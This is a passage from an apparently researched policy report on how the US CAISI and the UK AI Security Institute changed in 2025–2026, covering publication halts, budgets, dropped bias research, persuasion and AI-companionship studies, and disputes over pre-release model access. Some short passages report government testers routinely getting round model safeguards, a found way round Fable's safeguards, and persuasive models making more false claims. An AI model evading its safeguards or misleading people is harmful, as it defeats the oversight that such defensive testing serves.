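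Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Budd, a Republican, appealed to the administration's priorities, arguing that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models and that open findings helped American researchers and companies.

Three weeks later, on 17 July, the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2, which it had completed on 8 July, according to the summary page by CAISI (2026). The full document is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's stock-market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day of release. The centre published its assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July and later published one of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August.

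The halt was therefore either narrower or much shorter than the first reports suggested. Officials may have meant it to cover only American models, especially unreleased ones that companies had shared in confidence. That would fit the centre's public assessments since June, which have all been of Chinese models. But the same was true in the year before June, so an order limited to American models would have stopped reports that the centre was hardly publishing anyway, though it might have been preparing some. And if the aim was to keep the hacking ability of American models secret, it is odd that the GLM-5.2 report included Mythos Preview's scores on two hacking tests.

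Officials may instead have stopped everything and then relented, or begun to approve reports one at a time. The gap of five and a half weeks between the Journal's story and the GLM-5.2 release is consistent with this. The administration has not published the instruction, and the evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The chemistry benchmark of October 2026, DualChem, is easier to reconcile with a halt. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, published it, and the centre had helped under a research agreement from February 2025, before the renaming. DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules, where the same knowledge could help a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale had tested about 30 frontier models on it. A typical model answered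 about half the questions correctly, and the best about two-thirds. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous.

An order to stop publishing the centre's reviews might not cover a company's results, and a benchmark is a tool for testing models rather than a government assessment of a particular model. But the government chose chemistry as the subject, so the release shows that the centre's work on weapons risks could still reach the public through a partner.

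Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to Lutnick in August that the centre had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship, although the Action Plan had told it to publish them "as appropriate". The June halt cannot be the original reason, because the centre had already left censorship out of its DeepSeek V4 Pro assessment, published on 1 May. It may have stopped running the test, or run it without publishing the results.

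The centre was still publishing research when an Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News, said it had "stopped publishing its research". It had published the practices for control incidents only weeks before, and it published the draft on uplift a fortnight later. The public still has no full account of the results of the centre's tests of American models, which are the models most Americans use.

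### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct the centre. The Action Plan had urged agencies, including the centre, to recruit leading AI researchers, and Burns was one. The appointment lasted four days, according to Khanna and Transformer. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that a department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

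The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Khanna wrote that many people believed hostility to Anthropic had motivated the removal. That is plausible, but the department did not give it as a reason.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, got the job instead and resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but in April the department's spokesman had announced Fall as "the next Director" without mentioning a short term. Arvind Raman, an engineer who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent successor within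 weeks but had not done so by November, according to the AP.

This turnover seems to have had more to do with politics in Washington, and with the lack of a statute protecting the centre's director, than with the 2025 mandate or the hacking results. There was more continuity below the director. Transformer reported that Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research on OpenAI's models, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July, and that testing and research were continuing as they had under Biden.

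### The two budgets

The AP put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer reported that the British institute had "almost six times" the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. Both funding comparisons are right, because they count different things. Besides the $10 million from Congress, the centre has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. It is spending the loan over two years, which brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million.

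At the exchange rate Gregory Allen used in 2024, the British institute's £66 million is around $86 million. That is between eight and nine times what Congress provides the American centre, and a little under six times the centre's total with the loan. In 2024 the ratio was six or seven to one. The gap in regular funding has widened because only the British budget has grown, though the loan offsets this for two years.

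So the administration didn't cut the centre when it renamed it, but it didn't fund the centre's longer list of tasks either. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. In June a House committee worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that would write the centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. A more ambitious draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. It would also license private auditors of AI companies, with the centre overseeing the auditors.

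### Closer to the White House

Two former officials told the AP that the centre had begun reporting informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the centre. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry, including findings on cyber-attacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do this work. The worry is harder to dismiss because the arrangement has no written rules, so outsiders cannot see who may delay a report or ask for changes to it.

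Others told the AP that working closer to the President could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. The events of June support them. White House officials ordered a pause in the centre's publications even though it was inside the Commerce Department, formally at some distance from the White House. That distance also left the centre with little part in the decisions about Anthropic's models, and few of the people in charge seem to have used its test results.

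The two arguments concern influence and independence, and the centre could gain one while losing the other. Secret advice that ministers act on, such as the British institute's, has some value. But a centre that compares American products with Chinese ones also needs outsiders to trust its comparisons, so it must be free to publish results its superiors dislike. In May 2026, before the halt and the first reports of the new arrangement, the centre published its finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American model.

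## Did the two bodies stop studying bias and other societal harms?

The British institute has published no research on bias since Kyle renamed it, but it had published very little before. Since the renaming it has greatly expanded its research on how AI persuades people and how people become attached to it, both of which the government had counted, along with bias, as societal harms in 2023. In the United States, the argument over bias began three months before Lutnick renamed the American centre, and was partly about what "bias" means.

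### How much work on bias was there?

A week before the institute opened, Sunak first promised that it would study bias and misinformation as well as the most extreme risks (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave "humanity losing control of AI completely" as an example of those extreme risks. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, told MPs that the government "very much" saw bias and discrimination as dimensions of safety, according to UK Parliament's transcript. DSIT suggested in the founding paper that the institute might develop ways to search training data for bias.

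The published results consist of two demonstrations for the summit, which UK AISI wrote up in February 2024. In one, staff repeated an earlier academic study of stereotypes in AI-generated images, using the same prompts on newer models and taking the first 12 pictures from each. The pictures were better, but the stereotypes persisted. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still produced mostly people who were not white.

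The other was the career-advice test, in which a model recommended diplomacy far more often to a teenager with affluent parents. Staff had the model play the user's friend, as some apps do, and varied the teenager's sex and the parents' jobs. Many earlier tests had measured bias that had no obvious consequence. Staff chose career advice because a biased recommendation could cost someone earnings.

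In the same post, UK AISI said its next societal evaluations would concentrate on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. Its plans for testing models before release covered how talking to AI affects people and what they use it for, but did not mention bias. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, was to lead this work. The institute was therefore already moving away from bias a year before Kyle excluded it.

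The table compares the societal harms in DSIT's 2023 plan with what the institute published, based mainly on the list of posts on AISI's blog, which runs to October 2026.

| Subject in the 2023 plan | Before February 2025 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Demonstrations on images and career advice | None |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Demonstration of a fake social media persona | Persuasion study; research on deception and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) |
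| Psychological effects | Study of whether people want human-like AI | Trials of AI companionship |
| Democracy and trust | None | Study of voters' use of chatbots |
| Privacy | None | Joint international test of whether agents leak sensitive information |

### Where did Kyle send the work?

On 24 February 2025, Kyle told Parliament that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The Challenge ended the next month.

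The Challenge was a small grant scheme that DSIT launched in 2023 with Innovate UK, a public funding agency. It paid just over £465,000 to four projects on universities, finance, hospitals and recruitment, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). The recruitment project is the closest to what the institute might have done. The company Coefficient Systems generated hundreds of nearly identical CVs and gave them names associated with four ethnic groups. It then asked nine language models to rank the candidates for four jobs, and repeated this 200 times for each job and model.

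The models showed racial and gender bias, but not always in the expected direction. One model favoured black candidates for a job in human resources and Asian candidates for one in software engineering. It also tended to prefer women for the first job and men for the second. Averaging across jobs could hide such preferences, because they would partly cancel out.

In the hospital project, King's College London tested a model that doctors were piloting to predict cardiac arrest. Tests on more than 10,000 patient records showed that it did worse for people with short medical histories, including younger patients and emergency admissions. The team changed the model's design and added clinical guidelines to correct for women's under-representation in the training data. In a workshop, clinicians agreed with the improved model about 90% of the time.

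In December 2025, DSIT reported that all four projects had found some bias. It said the findings should inform "future work" but announced no second round.

The other programme, AI assurance, has lasted longer and has more money, but it is only loosely about bias. Assurance means checking whether an AI system does what its developer or owner claims, much as an auditor checks a company's accounts. The assurance team belonged to DSIT's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which had about 33 staff in spring 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*. DSIT broke up the unit about three weeks before Kyle's Munich speech. The unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) said that assurance would move to a new AI Opportunities Unit.

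That September DSIT published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which is mainly a plan to help Britain's AI assurance industry grow. It deals with shortages of skilled staff and the quality of private assurance firms. The government also promised a code of ethics, a possible certification scheme and an £11 million innovation fund in *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*. Computer Weekly reported that in 2026 the government set up a consortium led by BCS, the British computing society, to develop the profession.

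An £11 million fund is more than 20 times the size of the Challenge, and better auditors could find more biased hiring tools if someone asked them to look. In a voluntary market, auditors will mostly check for bias when a customer wants to know or fears a discrimination claim, and the applicants a biased tool rejects are not the auditors' customers.

### Persuasion stayed on the agenda

Bias and manipulation are different problems, although officials put them under one heading in 2023. A chatbot that steers poorer teenagers away from careers in diplomacy is biased even if it never argues with anyone, and one that talks voters out of their opinions could do so without bias if it treats them all alike.

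*Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute published in May 2025, lists "human influence" as one of six risk areas and does not include bias in any of them. The institute gave security reasons for studying influence. Criminals could use persuasive AI to trick people into letting them into computer systems, and an AI that could deceive its overseers would be harder to control. It is difficult to make a similar case for studying a hiring tool that marks down women, which probably explains why the institute kept working on influence after the renaming but dropped bias.

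The institute's largest published study in this area is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Five of the ten authors, including Summerfield, worked at the institute.

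Participants rated how far they agreed with a political position before and after talking to a model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the position using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or giving a lot of information. They measured persuasion by comparing participants' average opinion after the conversation with that of a control group who had no such conversation. Anna Gausen, a researcher at the institute, put the effect for frontier models at 12 to 16 percentage points in a talk, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025).

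A model's later training affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that a small open model trained on examples of successful persuasion matched or beat much larger frontier models. This is a problem for any policy that covers only the biggest developers, because a political campaign could train a small model itself. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect.

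Models were most persuasive when they gave a lot of information. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, so a 10-point shift in opinion would become about 13 points. But when the researchers checked 466,769 factual claims, they found that methods that made models more persuasive, including this one, also tended to make more of their claims false. This may be because a model that keeps adding facts runs out of reliable ones. The researchers did not conclude that falsehoods persuade better.

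The participants had agreed to take part in a survey, and it is unclear how many voters would choose to have a long political argument with a chatbot. Still, the study covers both manipulation and misinformation, the latter of which was one of the two social harms Sunak had named. It also shows how hard it is to keep government scientists from making political judgements, which Kyle wanted them to avoid. Checking hundreds of thousands of claims about political issues means deciding what is true, which can be as contentious as deciding what is fair.

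### Emotional dependence

The institute has also studied people who treat AI as a friend. In a trial led by Hannah Kirk, 3,500 people talked to AI systems over a month. The researchers varied how far the model tried to form a relationship with the user. They did this in small steps using steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that strengthen or weaken a chosen trait.

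*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that people became most attached to models set to be moderately relationship-seeking, and that a very high setting put them off. Over the month, participants enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less but wanted their company more and found separation more distressing. Gausen added that emotional conversations lifted people's mood at the time but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. A company that trains its models on users' immediate reactions could therefore make them more habit-forming without making users happier.

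The institute also funds outside research on the subject, including a project on the design of AI companions, announced in Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers at Trinity’s AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant*. It helped fund a survey of 2,000 British adults for the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*.

In 2025 the AI Security Institute also set up a team on "societal resilience". It cited chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm and AI tools that were undermining learning in schools as reasons. The team was to concentrate on sectors where AI affects people's lives in ways they cannot control or consent to. Automated hiring or lending could easily fit that description, but the risks the team planned to track include unreliable outputs, overreliance and job losses, and not discrimination.

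### "Ideological bias" in the United States

The American centre had less of this work to stop, because Kelly had left biased hiring and lending mostly to existing regulators. The first change affected its outside partners. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had sent members of the centre's research consortium a new agreement. According to EMEA Tribune's repost of the story, *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". It had also dropped references to labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content came from, two ways of dealing with deepfakes.

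In *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science*, Smith (2025) linked the new wording to Trump's January order, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Fairness researchers usually study whether a system treats groups of people differently without good reason, whereas ideological bias usually means that a model favours some political opinions over others. The CV test in Britain measured unequal treatment of groups, so a model could fail it without expressing a political view.

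The new agreement set out what NIST wanted from its partners. They could still study fairness elsewhere, and the agreement did not govern the centre's own staff. But it showed researchers which work the government would welcome, and later instructions followed the same priorities. The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's guidance on managing AI risks. An executive order issued the same day, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The closest the centre has come to publishing a test of ideological bias is its 2025 work on Chinese Communist Party narratives.

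Some work on bias remained in NIST's programme. In May 2026 the agency dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and said it would now concentrate on "AI innovation and adoption", according to The National (2026). One of the consortium's six new task groups covers the bias and limitations of generative tools, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported. The group might study discrimination, political slant or both. Outsiders may have trouble finding out, since NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, according to FedScoop.

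### Was much lost?

Bhatti, of the Center for Data Innovation, thought the British exclusion changed little because the institute's focus had "always been primarily on extreme risks". The published record mostly supports this. Bhatti also said the institute would no longer commit to considering disinformation, but Kyle had not announced this and the institute's later research contradicts it.

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* offered another explanation, that the institute would now study only harms with "a clear perpetrator", such as fraud. This fits the examples in the press release but not the institute's later work on lonely people becoming dependent on chatbots, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

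Critics of the exclusion were more concerned with what the institute had committed to do. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that the government risked leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed after promising to tackle them through the institute. Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Dudfield feared that big internet platforms would decide which data to train AI models on without democratic debate.

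Birtwistle's warning was too broad, given the later work on persuasion and companionship, but it was right about bias. The bias work the institute gave up was more a plan than a working programme, and the alternatives Kyle offered did not replace it.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the subject to others. The institute says it gives priority to work that a government body is best placed to do. Testing a model's knowledge of weapons may require state secrets, while a university or a small company can test for bias with invented CVs. But outsiders can usually test a model only after its release, when employers may already be using it to sort applications. The institute often gets models before release, when a developer can correct a bias more easily.

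## What became of cooperation between the two bodies?

The two institutes tested unreleased American models together in 2024 and continued to work together after their governments renamed them. But in September 2026, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. It reportedly withdrew the request in October.

### The 2024 memorandum

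On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. The US Department of Commerce presented it as following through on commitments made at Bletchley. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, collaborate on research and explore staff exchanges. They would also share information "across the breadth of their activities", as far as national laws and their contracts allowed.

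These were statements of intent, and none of them concerned access to unreleased models, so the memorandum gave Britain a scientific partner but no right of access to American companies' models. Each institute had to arrange access with the developers, and the exception for contracts could let a company stop one institute from telling the other what it had learned.

In mid-2024 Britain was ahead of the United States in testing models. The British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, two months before the American institute had an agreement with any developer. Jackson reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the American work would build on that test.

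### What each side found

The institutes first practised on an open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which they and Singapore's institute tested on three standard benchmarks in October and November 2024. One of the benchmarks covered 14 languages. According to NIST, the partners acknowledged that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for current models, but their aim was to learn how to run a test together. Their experts met weekly to coordinate the work.

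The two tests of unreleased models that autumn were more ambitious. They covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests and they published the results side by side, so "joint" slightly overstates the cooperation. The scores below, in per cent, come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best rival" is the highest score among the other models in the same exercise.

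| Test | Institute | New Sonnet | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| Software engineering | UK | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| General reasoning | UK | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

The two institutes got opposite results on hacking both times. Sonnet came slightly behind its best rival in the American test and ahead in the British one, while o1 led in the American test and trailed in the British one. Some of this is noise, since the American gap between Sonnet and its best rival was one challenge out of 40, and NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. o1's lead in the American test was more substantial, because it solved three cryptography challenges that no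 other model had solved. A government that relied on only one institute could have misjudged how a new model compared with its rivals.

The scores also changed over time. The o1 exercise used the same four comparison models as the Sonnet exercise, but the best hacking score the British institute recorded for them rose from 36% to 46% in a month. The best score the American institute recorded for improving a machine-learning model fell from 57% to 49%. The institutes probably changed how they ran the tests. They certainly did so for o1, which had trouble using software tools until they adapted the set-up to help it recover from errors.

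Each institute contributed something that the other lacked. The American institute used public hacking challenges, but for o1 it brought in specialists from the NSA and three other federal bodies. The British institute wrote 32 of its 47 hacking challenges and kept them private. It also tested biological abilities but did not publish the results, so all the published biology findings came from the American institute. In those tests, both models did about as well as rival models, and improved when the testers gave them specialist software.

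The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet. Both found that they could routinely get round the safeguards, as other researchers had found with other companies' models.

### Safeguard testing in 2025

The two bodies continued to work together after both were renamed. In September 2025, three months after Lutnick renamed the American centre, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of a year's work with the two bodies.

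Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company's occasional consultations with the two bodies had grown into continuing access at several stages of a model's development. Both bodies tested the system that Anthropic uses to detect and block attempts to get round Claude's safeguards, including before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found a range of weaknesses. Anthropic fixed some individually, and one led it to redesign the underlying structure of its safeguards.

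The two bodies divided the work at OpenAI. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the American centre found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its users, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. An account that lists this many faults is more credible than general praise would be, although the companies had an interest in looking cooperative.

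The two governments described the work in similar terms. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says that President Trump's AI Action Plan gave the centre the task and that the research was done "in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* welcomes the "UK-US partnership on AI security". Lutnick had told the centre to resist burdensome foreign regulation, but its scientists evidently still worked with the British government's testers.

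The two bodies were still publishing joint work in July 2026, when they released their assessment of Kimi K3. In 2024 they had reported on unreleased American models, but Kimi K3 was Chinese, and studying it together did not require the US government to share anything valuable with the British government.

### The international network loses "safety" too

Both bodies also belong to a wider network, which ten members set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The United States chaired it at first.

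In December 2025 the American centre hosted the network's members in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The group then became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) described the change as one of a series of such renamings.

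This time the members replaced "safety" with "measurement" rather than "security". They could agree on measurement without agreeing about what AI policy is for. The AI Security Institute wrote that countries needed shared ways of understanding AI to build trust. NIST described the American role in terms of promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. NIST also noted that the early consensus in San Diego reflected much of the centre's work, including its draft guidance on benchmark tests. So the Americans still had considerable influence over the content after Britain became coordinator.

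Leading the network gives Britain a say in how governments test models. It does not give Britain any models to test.

### The June 2026 restriction

The first serious strain on cooperation came in June 2026, when Lutnick's department imposed export controls on Anthropic after researchers at Amazon had found a possible way round the safeguards on its Fable model. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the company's newest models, Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times.

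Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told the paper that export controls were badly suited to this problem. They kept the models from allied governments just when those governments were supposed to be using them for cyber-defence.

The effect on British testers is less clear. They had tested Mythos and Fable before launch, when the controls were not yet in place. The ban would have covered most of them as foreign nationals, but neither government has said publicly whether the institute lost its access. Any interruption was short. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) shows that the institute was running Mythos 5 in its hacking tests by July. The United States lifted the controls on Fable that month. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that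 Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the American government more early access.

Meanwhile, the US government was taking more control over who had access to new models. In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The British institute evidently still tested the model, because OpenAI's safety document for it listed weaknesses the institute had found. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

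Even so, the British institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models that summer, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). Cavanaugh and Singer attributed this to the trust the institute had earned, and warned that nobody knew on what terms Britain would have access to advanced AI in future.

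### Who kept Mythos 5.1 from the British testers?

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. About a week later the Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to the British institute before its release, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that it had not had access.

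The loss was partial, because British testers could use Fable 5.1 like any other customer after its launch. Anthropic explained when it released the two models that Fable is the same model as Mythos 5.1 but has stricter safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Those safeguards block some of the abilities that the institute most wants to measure.

OpenAI, by contrast, shared its new model. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, a week earlier.

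British officials suspected that Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration, and they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Some worried that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The suspicion was unconfirmed in early September, because Anthropic had given no reason for the limit. The limit may not have been aimed at Britain in particular, since the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get Mythos 5.1 either, though it began testing the older Mythos 5 that week after months of talks.

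Better evidence of American pressure emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The office's head, Sean Cairncross, had reportedly helped to pause the American centre's publications in June. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official defended the policy, telling Politico that the government wanted to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

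The request is therefore well supported, even though the officials who confirmed it were anonymous. Its connection with Mythos 5.1 is probable but unproven. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model and that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access at home and abroad, which suggests the government had a say from the start. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, states that a White House order in September prompted the restriction, but Anthropic launched the model on the first day of that month. An earlier understanding would fit the dates better, and the senior official did describe the policy as applying to "every new frontier model".

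If the policy was that general, OpenAI's sharing of GPT-6 Astra with British staff before launch needs an explanation. American agencies may have finished testing the model before the British staff saw it, which would have complied with the request, but no published account gives the order of the tests.

It is also unclear how many models the request affected. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Ross Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover these models too, but neither company confirmed whether the British institute had seen them.

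### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, so American developers could again share models with Britain before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Reuters account that The Straits Times carried the next day, reported that neither the administration nor the two companies had responded to Reuters.

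According to Butcher, the change followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and covered Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, Politico had named only Anthropic and OpenAI, so Google DeepMind may never have been under the restriction. DeepMind is based in London, but its American ownership is enough to bring its models within the US government's reach.

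Permission to share does not guarantee access, because sharing is still voluntary. By the end of November the British institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model. This shows that cooperation with OpenAI continued, but it does not show that the institute had the model before its release. There is no comparable evidence that Anthropic has given the institute another unreleased model since the reversal.

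### Other partners

Britain had begun to look for other partners before any of these disputes. On 28 April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She told reporters that the institute's test of Mythos Preview that month had attracted interest from abroad, and that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models at the network's next meeting, in July. She said this should not be seen as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

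A month later in Canberra, Narayan and Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, signed a memorandum between the British institute and the Australian AI Safety Institute. According to ADS Advance's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026), the two institutes will track what frontier models can do, particularly in cyber-attacks and cyber-defence, and share what they learn. They will also research new risks and work on international best practice for testing, and they may exchange staff.

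Much of this resembles the Anglo-American memorandum of 2024, but no Australian company makes a model that rivals those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Partners like Australia can divide up the work on open-weight models, check one another's methods and put joint diplomatic pressure on Washington. They cannot replace access to unreleased American models, and Kendall's reassurance about the United States suggests that she knew this.

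### Did a shared vocabulary secure access?

After February 2025 both governments described AI testing mainly as a matter of security. If this was meant to protect British access to American models, it seemed to work for more than a year. The British institute continued to test those models under an administration that disliked much of what had been called "AI safety", and it received Mythos before any other foreign body. It might have fared worse under its old name, though there is no way to verify this.

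The timing is a problem for this theory. British pre-release testing and the joint reports of 2024 took place while the institutes still had "safety" in their names. In its account of the 2025 work, Anthropic said it valued governments' expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and working out how attackers might behave. The British institute already had that expertise before Kyle renamed it.

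The language of security did not help Britain in September 2026 either, when the American official cited security as the reason for making it wait. Two governments can agree that a model is a security matter and reach opposite conclusions. Britain thinks allies should examine a model that is very good at hacking as early as possible, while the United States may see such a model as a reason to protect its own networks first. ENISA also waited months for Mythos 5, although it is a cybersecurity agency in both name and function.

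Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, thinks the problem will last. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "unserious", according to The Next Web. The October reversal is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this forecast, but access is an unreliable basis for a strategy when a White House office can interrupt it with a request.

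Lobbying is the only reported cause of the reversal. Agreement on regulation does not explain it, because Narayan was at the time preparing a speech arguing that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, while Trump wanted them largely to do so. The institute's usefulness may have helped, since Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out that it had more capacity overall than the American centre. Cavanaugh and Singer suggested that Britain's makers of AI chips and scientific models could give it further leverage, because it would have something to offer in return.

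Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said the dispute showed that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. A British law could require a company to submit its model for testing before selling it in Britain. But if the US government forbade the company to hand the model over, the company would have to break one country's rules or stay out of the British market, in which case British testers would still not have the model.

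## Did Britain act with Washington, copy it or follow its own priorities?

No public evidence shows that Britain agreed its institute's new name with the US government. The institute had begun to move towards crime and away from bias before Trump won the November 2024 election, so the narrower remit was probably Britain's own choice for the most part. The name and the timing are harder to explain that way. Kyle announced the change three days after Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, and he seems to have written parts of the announcement with Americans in mind.

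### Three explanations

Britain acted with Washington if its ministers or officials agreed the change with the US government beforehand, or at least discussed it. It copied Washington if they followed American language or policy without such talks, to keep the new administration's favour or stay aligned with it. If neither happened, they changed the institute for British reasons and would have done much the same under another president.

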